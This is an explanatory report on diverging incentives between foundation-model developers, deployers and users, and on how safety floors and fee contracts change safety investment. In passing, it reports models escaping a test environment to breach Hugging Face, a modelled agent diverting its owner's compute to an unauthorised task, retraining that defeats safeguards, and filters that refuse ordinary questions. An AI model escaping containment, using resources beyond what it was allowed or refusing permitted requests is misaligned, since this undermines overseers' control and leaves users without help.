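# How incentives diverge between developers, deployers and users of foundation models, and what incentive design can do about it

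## Who builds, deploys and uses foundation models, and what each stands to gain or lose

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can serve as the base for many products. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are examples. Most people who rely on such a model don't deal with the company that trained it. They use it through a word processor or a shop's help page, where another firm has added its own instructions, data and filters. The product's safety therefore depends on several organisations and people, whose costs and revenues differ. Their incentives diverge when the choice that most benefits one of them leaves another, or an outsider, worse off. Incentive design is the attempt to change these gains and losses through rules, prices or contracts.

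### One chatbot, from training to harm

Suppose a travel agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about bookings and refunds. The chatbot depends on a developer, the firm that trains the underlying model and offers access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of training a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. The developer pays cloud firms, chip makers and data suppliers long before it earns anything. It then recovers the money through access fees, typically a price per token (a word or part of a word) for businesses and a monthly subscription for individuals.

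The travel agency is the deployer, the firm that builds the model into a product. It pays for every input and output token, so longer answers raise the developer's revenue and the agency's costs. The agency gains by selling holidays and spending less on call-centre wages. Sometimes another firm sits between the developer and the deployer and takes a share. For example, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud.

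The customer who types a question into the travel agency's chatbot is the user. She pays for her holiday but not for the chatbot, and she may lose her fare if it gives her the wrong refund rule. Other users pay directly, or through a bundle they did not choose. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of who takes part in AI supply chains, describes how Google added AI features to its Workspace business plans in January 2025, raised the price by $2 a month per customer and gave no way to opt out.

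Suppose the agency wants to stop paying token fees and switches to a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) a developer has released for download. It hires a contractor to retrain the model on old customer e-mails, which makes the contractor a modifier. The contractor earns a project fee and a cloud firm earns rent for computing, while the original developer may earn nothing and sees none of the traffic. Retraining can also undo the developer's protections. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have defeated safeguards with simple modifications to models.

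Suppose a fraudster poses as a customer and uses the chatbot to draft messages in the name of a small hotel, asking its guests to "confirm" their card numbers. The fraudster is also a user, but the guests who lose money and the hotel whose reputation suffers are third parties, who neither sold, bought nor used the chatbot. No payment links them to the developer or the agency, and they may never learn where the text came from.

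Each party's view of the system depends roughly on what it runs. The developer knows its training data, development problems and internal test results, but not the agency's refund records. The agency has chat logs and complaints but can't see the training. The user sees only the answer. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates the danger of these partial views with an imagined workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee types that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines, a third-party classification service labels the case a crisis, and a language model drafts a crisis response. His passing remark becomes a formal report on file, even though each component may have worked as its owner intended and a safety test of the language model alone would have found nothing wrong.

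### Longer chains, and who holds the power in them

Real products often combine more suppliers than the travel agency does. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents these arrangements as a directed graph. Each node is a component, such as a dataset or a model, and an arrow runs from it to whatever someone makes from it. In one example, one organisation trains a language model, a second fine-tunes it (retrains it on specialised data) into an app that summarises doctors' visits, and two hospitals supply the records. Because fine-tuning changes the model itself, nobody can easily tell from the finished app which component caused a fault.

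Hopkins and colleagues test what a deployer can find out and fix when its product relies on other firms' models. In one setting, an employer must explain why a hiring tool built on such models rejected an applicant. A common method estimates how small changes to the input alter the output, but it can take hundreds or thousands of queries to each model, and each query to a supplier's model costs money. The employer instead combines explanations that its suppliers provide. They prove that the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain of models. In simulations with small neural networks, the combined explanations differed more from directly computed ones as the chains grew longer and wider, and an applicant who followed them would have had to change more than necessary to reverse the decision.

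The same team trained over 10,000 small image classifiers to see how much upstream choices limit those who build on them. They trained base models under fairness constraints of varying strength, then fine-tuned new models from them. Stronger upstream constraints left a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness downstream, and the downstream builder's own settings mattered less than the upstream choice. Image classifiers with only the final layer retrained are very different from a commercial language model, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The travel agency is in a similar position, though, because it depends on design choices that it did not make, cannot easily inspect and may be unable to reverse.

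A company that wants to switch providers must test again, rebuild workflows and retrain staff. Hopkins and colleagues argue in their stakeholder study that, because there are only a few large providers, those providers can impose non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility. Cen and colleagues give some measure of this concentration, using relationships extracted from over 13,000 public documents in a search that began with 36 large model providers. Among 3,677 companies with established ties, the most connected tenth held about 80% of the tie strength, and about 85% for ties concerning AI models. These figures count reported relationships without weighting them by money, and a search that starts from large providers will find large providers at the centre. The results are consistent with a market of a few strong sellers, but they don't prove how strong any of them is.

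### What each party gains and what it pays

The table shows what each of the five parties stands to gain and lose by investing more in safety (spending to lower the chance or size of harm), doing more to prevent misuse, and disclosing more of what it knows. Each cell lists the gain first, then the loss.

| Party | Safety investment | Misuse prevention | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gains buyers who need reliability and avoids scandals; pays for tests and staff, and may lose sales to a faster rival | Avoids blame for abuse; loses fees on blocked requests and irritates honest deployers when filters refuse too much | Gains the trust of cautious buyers; gives rivals, claimants and attackers useful material |
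| Deployer | Cuts refunds and complaints; pays for checks and slower replies | Keeps its good name and its account with the developer; pays for monitoring and turns away some honest customers | Gets faults repaired sooner; admits weaknesses in its own product |
| Modifier | Wins repeat work from clients who test results; pays to test again after retraining | Gains some reputation; loses clients who want fewer restrictions | Clarifies which faults are its own; reveals its methods |
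| User | Avoids bad bookings; spends time checking answers | Faces less fraud; gives up some privacy and puts up with mistaken refusals | Helps to get errors corrected; spends time on reports and may reveal private details |
| Third party | Suffers less harm; can pay only for self-protection, such as fraud alerts | Suffers less fraud; has no contract through which to demand or buy a filter | Gains a route to compensation; pays to trace the source |

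What benefits one party often harms another. A developer that makes its model refuse risky topics protects itself in every deployment, but Hopkins and colleagues point out that a retailer's chatbot may then refuse ordinary questions about cleaning products or BB guns, and the retailer loses the customer. False output also burdens users, who, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), spend time and money verifying answers beforehand and correcting decisions afterwards. The time they spend checking is easy to overlook because no one bills for it.

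### Why the parties' sums come out differently

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a security breach that has probability *p*, costs the deployer *L*, and costs outsiders a further *e* dollars for each dollar the deployer loses. The deployer's expected loss is *p* × *L*, while society's is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*. To use invented numbers, if the travel agency has a 2% yearly chance of a breach that would cost it $500,000, and *e* is 1.5, its expected loss is $10,000 a year and society's is $25,000. A safeguard that costs $8,000 a year and halves the risk would cut society's expected loss by $12,500 but the agency's by only $5,000, so the agency has no financial reason to buy it.

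AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, can impose such costs on firms that had no part in the decision. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses the example of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper models an agent that diverts some of its owner's AI capacity to an unauthorised task. As useful capacity becomes scarcer, each remaining unit becomes more valuable, which weakens the agent's incentive to divert more if its objective includes the firm's core business. This effect depends on losses inside the firm, and private investors may still ignore losses to other firms.

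Free-riding means spending less because another party will do the work anyway. Suppose wrong refund answers cost the agency $1,250 a month, and a $500 human check would catch 80% of them. The check saves $1,000, so the agency pays for it. Then the developer adds a filter that removes 80% of the wrong answers. The agency's loss falls to $250, the check would save only $200, and the agency cancels it. Customers now see 20% of the original errors, instead of the 4% that would remain if both safeguards were in place and worked independently. Cancelling the check makes sense for the agency, and may make sense for everyone if the remaining errors do little harm. It becomes a problem when those errors cost customers more than they cost the agency, or when each firm relies on the other and neither acts. The next section covers formal models of split safety investment, which can be used to work out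 when that happens.

Moral hazard occurs when a party takes less care because someone else bears the loss or cannot see what it does. If the developer's terms leave every loss with the agency, the developer loses little from a false answer and has less reason to prevent the next one. If the developer instead refunded every misled customer, the agency could let its refund page go out of date at the developer's expense.

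Hidden information exists when one side of a deal knows something that matters to the other. Two developers may charge the agency the same price even though one has seen its model invent refund rules in internal tests. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described the consequence in the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer a price based on average quality, and sellers of good cars withdraw.

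A contract or rule is incentive-compatible if each party does best by behaving honestly or as intended. Suppose the developer offers the agency $800 a month off its bill for running the $500 human check. If the developer takes the agency's word, the agency gains $300 by running the check and $800 by claiming the discount and skipping it. If the developer instead inspects with probability *q* and charges a penalty *F* for a false claim, cheating yields $800 − *qF* on average, so honesty is at least as profitable once *qF* reaches $500. With an inspection one month in four, the penalty must be at least $2,000. This calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a proper check and that the agency can pay the penalty. Neither is certain in AI, and firms too small to pay for the harm they cause are a persistent problem for liability.

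### Harms that nobody can trace, and the pressure to release

Bengio and colleagues treat these problems as market failures. They argue that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. In the chatbot example, a wrong rule could cost ten thousand customers five dollars each, $50,000 in total, and hardly anyone would complain. If the harm surfaces two years later, the agency may have changed models in the meantime. If the cause could lie in the model, the retraining or the agency's own refund page, each firm can blame the others, which Hopkins and colleagues call a "nobody's fault" environment. Many of the losses also fall on third parties. Bengio and colleagues give the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, which causes victims psychological and social harm that is not reflected in the price of the system that produced the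 images.

Competition also discourages caution. A developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, a risk that would be smaller if every developer did the same testing. The same report extends the argument to governments, which may hesitate to slow domestic developers if they believe that other countries will not slow theirs.

Developers evidently have some incentive to spend on safety. Existing law lets victims seek compensation, large business customers can press their suppliers, and twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, most of them without any legal duty to do so. It is harder to say whether this incentive is enough. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on the long-term effect of voluntary measures, and they are uncertain how well present liability law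 fits general-purpose AI, because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Their report synthesises other people's research and words its claims about market failure cautiously ("may", "risks"). It gives good grounds for expecting too little investment in safety but does not estimate the shortfall.

The next sections test minimum safety rules, fee contracts between developers and deployers, rewards for disclosure, and liability for harm. They then examine insurance, outside audits, licences, auctions and subsidies.

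## How a safety rule on one firm changes what the other invests

When the travel agency cancelled its human check because the developer had added a filter, it relied on the developer's safety work instead of its own. A law can lead the developer to rely on the agency in the same way. If the law requires the agency to bring its chatbot up to a certain level of safety, the developer can count on the agency to supply whatever the underlying model lacks, and may invest less in the model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this possibility as a game between two firms in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They examine when a safety floor, a legal minimum level of safety, backfires by leaving the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

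Lawmakers have reasonable arguments for binding either deployers or developers. The deployer is the last firm to handle the product before it reaches the public, and it knows what the product is for. The developer's choices affect every product that uses its model. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares a rule on deployers alone to a food law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. A supplier that knows every restaurant will inspect its goods has less reason to inspect them itself.

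The game extends *Fine-Tuning Games* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, in which a developer and a deployer bargain over how to share revenue, then take turns improving a single quality, performance. The newer paper adds safety as a second quality to invest in, and a regulator who can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both.

### Two firms without a rule

Suppose the developer and the agency split the chatbot's revenue, with a share *d* for the developer and 1 − *d* for the agency. The developer moves first and raises the model's safety from zero to *s*₀, which costs it *c*₀·*s*₀². The agency sees the result and raises safety further, to *s*₁, at a cost of *c*₁·(*s*₁ − *s*₀)². Because costs grow with the square of the effort, the first improvements are cheap and later ones expensive. Customers then pay *r*·*s*₁, so a safer chatbot earns more. Either firm can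 walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Their profits are:

Developer: *d*·*r*·*s*₁ − *c*₀·*s*₀²

Deployer: (1 − *d*)·*r*·*s*₁ − *c*₁·(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

The solution starts from the last move. A little more safety earns the agency (1 − *d*)·*r* per unit, while the cost of each further unit climbs at the rate 2·*c*₁·(*s*₁ − *s*₀). The agency stops where the two are equal:

*s*₁ = *s*₀ + (1 − *d*)·*r* / (2·*c*₁)

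So the agency adds the same amount whatever the developer hands over. If the developer does one unit less, the finished chatbot is one unit less safe and the developer loses *d*·*r* in revenue. The developer weighs that loss against its own rising cost, 2·*c*₀·*s*₀, and chooses:

*s*₀ = *d*·*r* / (2·*c*₀)

With every constant at 1 and revenue split equally, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the agency raises it to 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875. Safety has no natural unit here, so these figures are meaningful only relative to one another.

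### The same firms under four rules

The table shows these two firms under different rules, with every constant still at 1 and *d* at one half. The figures are calculated from Laufer and colleagues' formulas. A floor on the developer sets a minimum for *s*₀, and a floor on the deployer sets a minimum for *s*₁.

| Rule | Developer's safety level (*s*₀) | Final safety (*s*₁) | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
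|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.40 on the deployer only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 1 on the deployer only | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the developer only | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the deployer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety floor of 0.40 on the agency makes the chatbot less safe, even though the two firms already reach 0.50 without it. The floor guarantees the developer a product of at least 0.40 even if the developer invests nothing. The developer would then earn half of that, 0.20, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it withdraws its 0.25. The agency raises its own contribution only from 0.25 to 0.40, so total safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The agency's profit drops from 0.1875 to 0.04 because it now bears the whole cost.

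A floor of 1 on the agency doubles safety, so a demanding rule on the deployer alone can work. If the developer did nothing, the agency would have to spend 1 to earn 0.5 and would withdraw, leaving both with nothing. The developer therefore provides just enough safety to keep the agency in business. That amount is 0.293, at which the agency's costs equal its revenue and the developer keeps 0.414, its best result in the table.

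With a floor of 0.5 on the developer alone, the agency gains. It adds its usual 0.25 to a better model and earns 0.3125. The developer spends four times as much on safety as before and earns less than it would with no rule. Safety rises to 0.75. The pair of floors raises safety to 1, the same level as the strict rule on the agency alone, but both firms earn more than they would with no rule.

### Why a weak floor can lower safety

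Without a rule, any cut in the developer's safety investment directly reduces the safety of the customer's product, and the developer shares the loss. When the agency must meet a binding safety floor, it has to make up for the developer's cut. The floor therefore removes the developer's reason to invest and doesn't give it another.

In the example, a deployer-only floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by carrying on as before. The developer stops investing once half the floor is more than 0.1875, which happens when the floor rises above 0.375. The finished chatbot is then less safe than it would have been with no rule, until the floor reaches 0.50. Safety falls by about a quarter when the floor is just above 0.375, and the loss shrinks as the floor approaches 0.50.

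The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the game with safety alone, whenever both firms receive some of the revenue, some deployer-only floor below the no-rule level backfires. In their proof, the floor is set slightly below that level. If the developer cuts back and lets the agency barely comply, the product is only slightly less safe, so the developer loses a little revenue but saves more than that on its own spending. If it can cut its spending to zero, doing so is profitable as long as the floor is less than *d*·*r* / (4·*c*₀) (0.125 in the example) below the no-rule level. If the agency would refuse a model with no safety work in it, the developer can't cut that far, but it can still cut enough to come out ahead.

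A regulator could easily end up in this range by making what careful firms already do the legal minimum for deployers. In the example, that means a floor of 0.50. Safety does not change, but the developer stops investing, its profit rises to 0.25, and the agency's profit falls to zero. If the regulator sets the floor slightly lower, to be lenient, safety falls as well.

According to the paper, the harmful range narrows when the deployer keeps more of the revenue, because the developer then contributes less to begin with and has less to withdraw. With the other constants unchanged, the range is 0.45 to 0.50 when the developer's share is 20%, and roughly 0.30 to 0.50 when it is 80%.

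A token floor for the developer may not prevent the problem. If the developer must reach 0.05 and the agency 0.40, the developer invests only 0.05, earns 0.1975, and safety still falls to 0.40. With a developer floor of 0.12, it would earn 0.1856 by investing the minimum and 0.1875 by investing 0.25 as before, so it invests 0.25 and safety returns to 0.50. A developer floor of 0.25, the amount it would have invested voluntarily, eliminates the harmful range. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in this game.

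A safety rule can backfire even when the two firms settle their revenue split after they learn of the rule. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games that also included performance. They tried splits that maximise the firms' total profit, the product of their profits, and the smaller of the two profits. At least one rule backfired under each of these ways of bargaining.

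Bargaining limits the damage in the game with safety alone. Under a deployer-only floor of 0.49, firms that bargain to maximise their total profit give the developer almost 88% of the revenue. The developer then invests 0.245, the agency brings safety to 0.49, and the agency makes no profit. For firms that bargain this way, the formulas give a range of harmful floors from about 0.44 to 0.50, much narrower than the range under a fixed equal split.

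### Why both firms can prefer a pair of floors

If one company owned both stages of the chatbot, it would invest more than the two firms do, because it would keep all of each extra unit of revenue, while the developer and the agency each keep half. With every constant at 1, it would raise safety to 0.5 at the first stage and to 1 at the second, for a total profit of 0.5. The two separate firms earn 0.375 between them. Safety floors at those levels make the two firms behave like the single owner.

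The strict rule on the agency alone also produces a safety level of 1, but the agency contributes 0.707 of it and the developer 0.293. Because costs rise with the square of effort, this costs more than an even split. The firms' total profit is 0.414, and the developer takes all of it.

Laufer and colleagues' second general result is that such pairs can raise both firms' profits. Suppose a regulator sets the developer's floor slightly above what it would choose without a rule, by an amount *e*, and raises the deployer's floor by 2*e*. Each firm then has to do *e* more work. The developer's profit rises by *d*·*r*·*e* − *c*₀·*e*², and the deployer's by (1 − *d*)·*r*·*e* − *c*₁·*e*². Both changes are positive for a small enough *e*, because each firm bears only the cost of its own extra work but shares in the revenue from both firms' work. In the example, *e* = 0.1 lifts each profit from 0.1875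 to 0.2275. The gain peaks at *e* = 0.25, where the floors are 0.5 and 1. At *e* = 0.5, where the floors are 0.75 and 1.5, each firm earns the same as with no rule, and above that both earn less.

The firms need a law to reach a result they both prefer because a promise between them would not hold. Suppose they promise each other to invest 0.5 each. The developer keeps its word and delivers a model with a safety of 0.5. The agency has promised to bring it to 1, which would earn it 0.25. If it adds only its usual 0.25 instead, it earns 0.3125, and the developer is left with 0.125, less than it gets by ignoring the promise. Foreseeing this, the developer invests only 0.25 from the start. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A legally binding floor on the agency removes the temptation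 to break the promise, so the developer can invest knowing that the agency must follow. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device and point out that the firms would be willing to pay for it, up to 0.125 between them in this example.

A contract might achieve the same result as a law. Laufer and colleagues allow only contracts that divide revenue in fixed proportions, and they acknowledge that other contracts could lead to different results. If the developer could sue an agency that skipped the agreed tests, the two might reach 0.5 and 1 without a law. The argument for a law over a contract therefore depends on something outside the game. For example, a developer with thousands of customers may find it too expensive to write and police a separate safety clause for each. The difficulty of measuring safety doesn't favor a law, because a regulator would also have to measure safety to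 enforce a floor.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the value of commitment may help explain why some firms openly call for regulation. The table also suggests a less flattering explanation. The developer earns 0.25 under the pair of floors but 0.414 when a strict floor binds only the agency, so a developer that asks lawmakers to regulate "uses, not models" may be asking for the rule that shifts the most profit to it.

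### When safety and performance compete

Firms also spend money on making a chatbot quicker and more capable, and this can make safety work cheaper or dearer. A filter that refuses too many questions makes the travel chatbot less useful. Cleaning up old refund records, on the other hand, makes its answers both more accurate and less likely to mislead. The full version of the game has each firm choose a level of performance, *a*, and a level of safety, *b*. Customers pay *r*ₐ for each unit of performance and *r*ᵦ for each unit of safety. A firm that adds both pays:

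*c*ₐ·*a*² + 2·*k*·*a*·*b* + *c*ᵦ·*b*²

The number *k* measures how performance work and safety work affect each other's cost. When *k* is zero, neither affects the other. When it is negative, each makes the other cheaper, and when it is positive, each makes the other more expensive. If *c*ₐ, *c*ᵦ and *k* are all 1, one unit of performance or one unit of safety costs 1 alone, but the two together cost 4.

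Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak deployer-only floor can still backfire if, for both firms, *k* is smaller than each of √(*c*ₐ·*c*ᵦ), *c*ₐ·*r*ᵦ/*r*ₐ and *c*ᵦ·*r*ₐ/*r*ᵦ. When all the other constants are 1, *k* must be below 1. If customers pay four times as much for performance as for safety, the limit drops to 0.25. When *k* is below the limit, the firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. If combining the two cost so much that the firms invested only in performance, they would have no voluntary safety work to cut, so no floor could make the product less safe.

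The result on paired floors also requires that *k* not be too far below zero. When safety work makes performance much cheaper, the market already rewards firms for doing both, so forcing both firms to do slightly more may not raise their profits. A floor could still raise safety, but the firms would have less reason to welcome it.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated what happens as safety and performance become more expensive to combine. With no rule, investment generally falls until the firms prefer to work on one quality alone. If the safety floor applies only to the developer, the developer eventually handles safety while the deployer handles performance. If it applies only to the deployer, the developer spends only on performance, and the deployer raises safety to the legal minimum and gradually loses its reason to improve performance as well. With floors on both firms, performance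 falls as the two qualities become harder to combine. When *k* is negative, two regulated firms both exceed the legal minimum. A floor that has no downside for customers in one market may therefore make the product much less useful to them in another.

One developer usually serves many markets. In another example, a single developer supplied deployers in healthcare, law and finance, and the same safety floor applied to all the deployers. Safety fell in all three markets. Setting floors for both the developer and the deployers avoided this and raised safety in the least safe market.

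### Which assumptions carry the result

The game assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. If they pay half as much for safety in the simple version, the safety level without a rule halves to 0.25, and the range of floors that reduce safety halves to 0.1875–0.25. A floor of 0.40 on the agency, which lowered safety in the original example, now raises it from 0.25 to 0.40. A regulator therefore can't tell whether a floor is weak without knowing how safe the product would be with no rule, and nobody can observe that directly once the rule is in force. A later section discusses whether customers can recognise safety well enough to pay for it.

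The agency in the game has only one supplier, and the result could change if it had two. The agency earns 0.04 under the 0.40 floor from a developer that invests nothing, but it would earn 0.1875 from a rival that still delivered 0.25. The rival would take the business because it otherwise earns nothing. This reasoning leaves out the cost of switching. Laufer and colleagues leave the effect of competition open, and the next section examines a later model in which no backfiring occurs.

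Competition can also reduce safety for a different reason. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn of a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the chance of a harmful outcome rises. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Commitment is valuable in both models, but here a firm makes it to its rivals instead of to a customer. The race model has no deployer, so it doesn't show whether rivalry among developers would widen or narrow the harmful range.

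Laufer and colleagues also assume that every firm obeys the floor. Suppose the agency could ignore the 0.40 floor without being caught. If the developer had done no safety work, the agency would add 0.25 and earn 0.0625, more than the 0.04 it gets by complying. A developer that expected this would earn only 0.125 by doing nothing, so it would go back to investing 0.25, and safety would stay at 0.50. Safety is lowest when the developer expects the agency to comply and the agency cheats. It then falls to 0.25, half the level without a rule. In the model, the floor therefore backfires because the developer expects it to be enforced.

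The agency must also be able to see how safe the developer's model is before deciding what to add. If it had to choose its own effort without knowing this, it could not make up for a cut by the developer. The finished chatbot would be less safe, as it would be without a rule, and the developer would have no reason to make the cut. Real deployers are somewhere in between, because testing the finished chatbot will reveal some gaps and miss others.

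In the game, the deployer can only add to the developer's safety work, but Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can undo that work. A minimum safety requirement on the developer gives customers little protection if the deployer can remove the safeguards it required. Laws that bind firms that modify models address this gap, and are covered later in the discussion of misuse.

The profits in the table also leave out third parties. Laufer and colleagues call a pair of floors mutually beneficial when it benefits the two firms. Suppose each unit of safety also saves outsiders 0.5, an invented figure. The pair of floors that is best for everyone together is then 0.75 and 1.5, at which each firm earns 0.1875, the same as with no rule. The firms would prefer to stop at 0.5 and 1. Outsiders do just as well under the strict rule on the agency alone, which gives the same safety as floors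 of 0.5 and 1, though they might do worse later if an agency that earns nothing closes down. Firms that support regulation as a way to bind each other can be expected to support it only up to a point, and the larger the harm to outsiders, the further that point falls below the level that is best for everyone.

### What field evidence would have to measure

These results are theoretical. The simulated games, 105,651 in the largest set, are computer solutions to the equations and contain no data about real firms. Laufer and colleagues offer no field evidence of backfiring, and they justify using a model partly by arguing that testing every regulatory option in practice would be "prohibitive". In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer adds that the model doesn't measure any existing law and can't settle whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. The theorems are reliable as statements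 about the game, but it would take evidence from real markets to show how often they resemble the game and whether the harmful range is wide enough to matter.

The EU AI Act could supply some evidence, because it places different duties on firms that provide general-purpose models and firms that build applications with them. Researchers could compare what developers spend on safety before and after a duty on deployers takes effect, but a fall in that spending wouldn't prove that the rule had backfired. In the example, a floor of 0.60 on the agency lets the developer free-ride by cutting its own contribution from 0.25 to about 0.05, but the chatbot's safety still rises from 0.50 to 0.60. To show that a rule backfired, a study would have to measure the finished product's safety and estimate what it would have been without the rule.

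## How competition and access fees change safety investment

The backfiring result came from a game in which a single deployer and the developer agreed on a revenue split before the developer did any safety work. Most deployers have rivals, and some agree on a price only after the developer has finished the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with both features. In that market, a safety floor never lowers total safety investment, although it can change who pays for it. The form of the access fee also affects the developer's safety work.

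### Four moves

Tsoy's example is close to the travel agency. Several competing agencies use one developer's model in their customer chatbots, which sometimes give bad advice about cancellation terms. The parties move in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in the model's safety.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety work to add.
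4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

An accident costs the agency money through lost reputation or a penalty. The developer loses nothing directly, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because an agency will pay more for a model that needs less extra work.

Both sides prevent accidents by collecting safety data, which are examples that train a model to avoid toxic answers, unqualified advice or help with misconduct. Tsoy relies on a pattern seen in machine learning, where errors tend to fall as a power of the amount of training data. If the power is 1, doubling the data halves the avoidable accidents. If it is one half, halving them takes four times as much data.

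### How much data an agency adds

Suppose the developer has collected *n* examples. They fit an agency's bookings less well than the agency's own records would, so they count as only *n*^*ρ* examples, where *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's data transfers. The agency adds *x* examples of its own at a price of *u* each. Its accident losses and data bill together come to:

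*G* / (*x* + *n*^*ρ*)^*v* + *u*·*x*

Here *v* is the power at which accidents fall. *G* combines the cost of accidents with the profit an agency loses to its rivals when its costs rise. The agency adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves, which happens at a total of *K* = (*v*·*G*/*u*)^(1/(1+*v*)). Its own contribution is therefore:

*x* = max(0, *K* − *n*^*ρ*)

If *v* is 1, *G* is $100,000 and an example costs $10, then *K* is 100. The hundredth example saves slightly more than $10, and the 101st would save slightly less than $10.

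Now let *ρ* be one half, so the developer's examples count as the square root of their number. If the developer collects 2,500 examples, they count as 50 and the agency adds 50. If it collects 6,400, they count as 80 and the agency adds 20. At 10,000, the agency adds nothing. A minimum data requirement for the developer below 10,000 therefore changes how much each contributes to the chatbot's safety but leaves the total at 100. If the developer collects 14,400, they count as 120, and the chatbot becomes safer than the agency would have made it.

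### What the fee repays

The developer's data reduces how much data each agency has to buy. With the numbers above, *n* examples from the developer save each agency $10 × √*n*, or $100 × √*n* across ten agencies. If the developer can generate its more generic examples for $1 each, the combined data bill for the developer and the ten agencies is lowest when the developer generates 2,500 of them.

The developer collects fewer examples because the fee gives it only part of the saving. In Tsoy's model, each agency bargains separately with the developer, and the two split the gain from their deal according to bargaining strength. With equal strength, the developer receives $50 × √*n* and stops at 625 examples. The agencies would be willing as a group to pay for more, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for data that also helps its rivals. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action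 problem.

The type of fee also affects how much the developer invests. Tsoy compares a fee per token with what the paper calls a subscription, under which the agency pays a lump sum plus the bare cost of running the model for each use, rather than a flat monthly price for unlimited use. A token fee raises the cost of each extra sale, so the agency charges more, sells less and loses some customers to rivals. Its profit therefore falls by more than the fee itself. With ten agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, each dollar the developer collects through token fees reduces the agency's profit by about $1.23. This makes the agency resist token fees, so the developer collects less of the saving and invests less.

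The table applies Tsoy's formulas to this example. Each chatbot ends up with safety data worth 100 examples in every row.

| Arrangement | Developer's examples | They count as | Each agency adds | Combined data bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token fees | 413 | 20 | 80 | $8,381 |
| Subscription fees | 625 | 25 | 75 | $8,125 |
| Floor of 2,500 on the developer | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | $7,500 |
| Floor of 10,000 on the developer | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | $10,000 |

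Subscription fees lead the developer to add more data than token fees do, but customers see no difference as long as the agencies are still adding data to reach their own target. The type of fee affects customers only when the developer's data alone takes the chatbot past that target. With a hundred agencies that each still aim for 100, the developer has so many buyers that it supplies all the data, for a total of about 136 under subscription fees and 124 under token fees.

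### Why rivals spend more than suits them jointly

Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of those sales come from its competitors. The deployer counts these sales as a gain, but for the industry they are mostly offset by the competitors' losses.

If ten half-similar agencies each aim for 100, the level that maximises their combined profit is only 50. But when the benefit to buyers is added to the profits, the best level is 97, almost what competition produces. With two such agencies the best level is about 115, so competition produces too little.

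These welfare figures leave out harm to customers that no fine covers. Tsoy shows in an appendix that counting this harm does not necessarily raise the best level of safety investment. A safer chatbot is cheaper to run and so sells more, and each extra sale brings whatever harm no amount of data can prevent. Counting the harm justifies more safety investment if that unavoidable part is small.

More competition can also lower safety targets. Agencies set targets above the level the industry would prefer, but competition leaves each of them with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of data. In a market of fixed size, going from two agencies with half-similar services to ten lowers each agency's target by about a third, from 100 to 67. With two agencies, making their services more alike lowers the target until the services are about two-thirds of the way to identical, then raises it.

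### Floors, fines and subsidies

A minimum safety level for the agencies' finished chatbots has no effect if it is below 100, because they already exceed it. To reach a minimum of 150 in the ten-agency example with subscription fees, each agency adds 125 examples instead of 75, while the developer still collects 625. Each agency spends $500 more on data and loses about $333 less to accidents. In the market with a hundred agencies, the developer meets the minimum for them by increasing its own data from about 18,400 to 22,500 examples.

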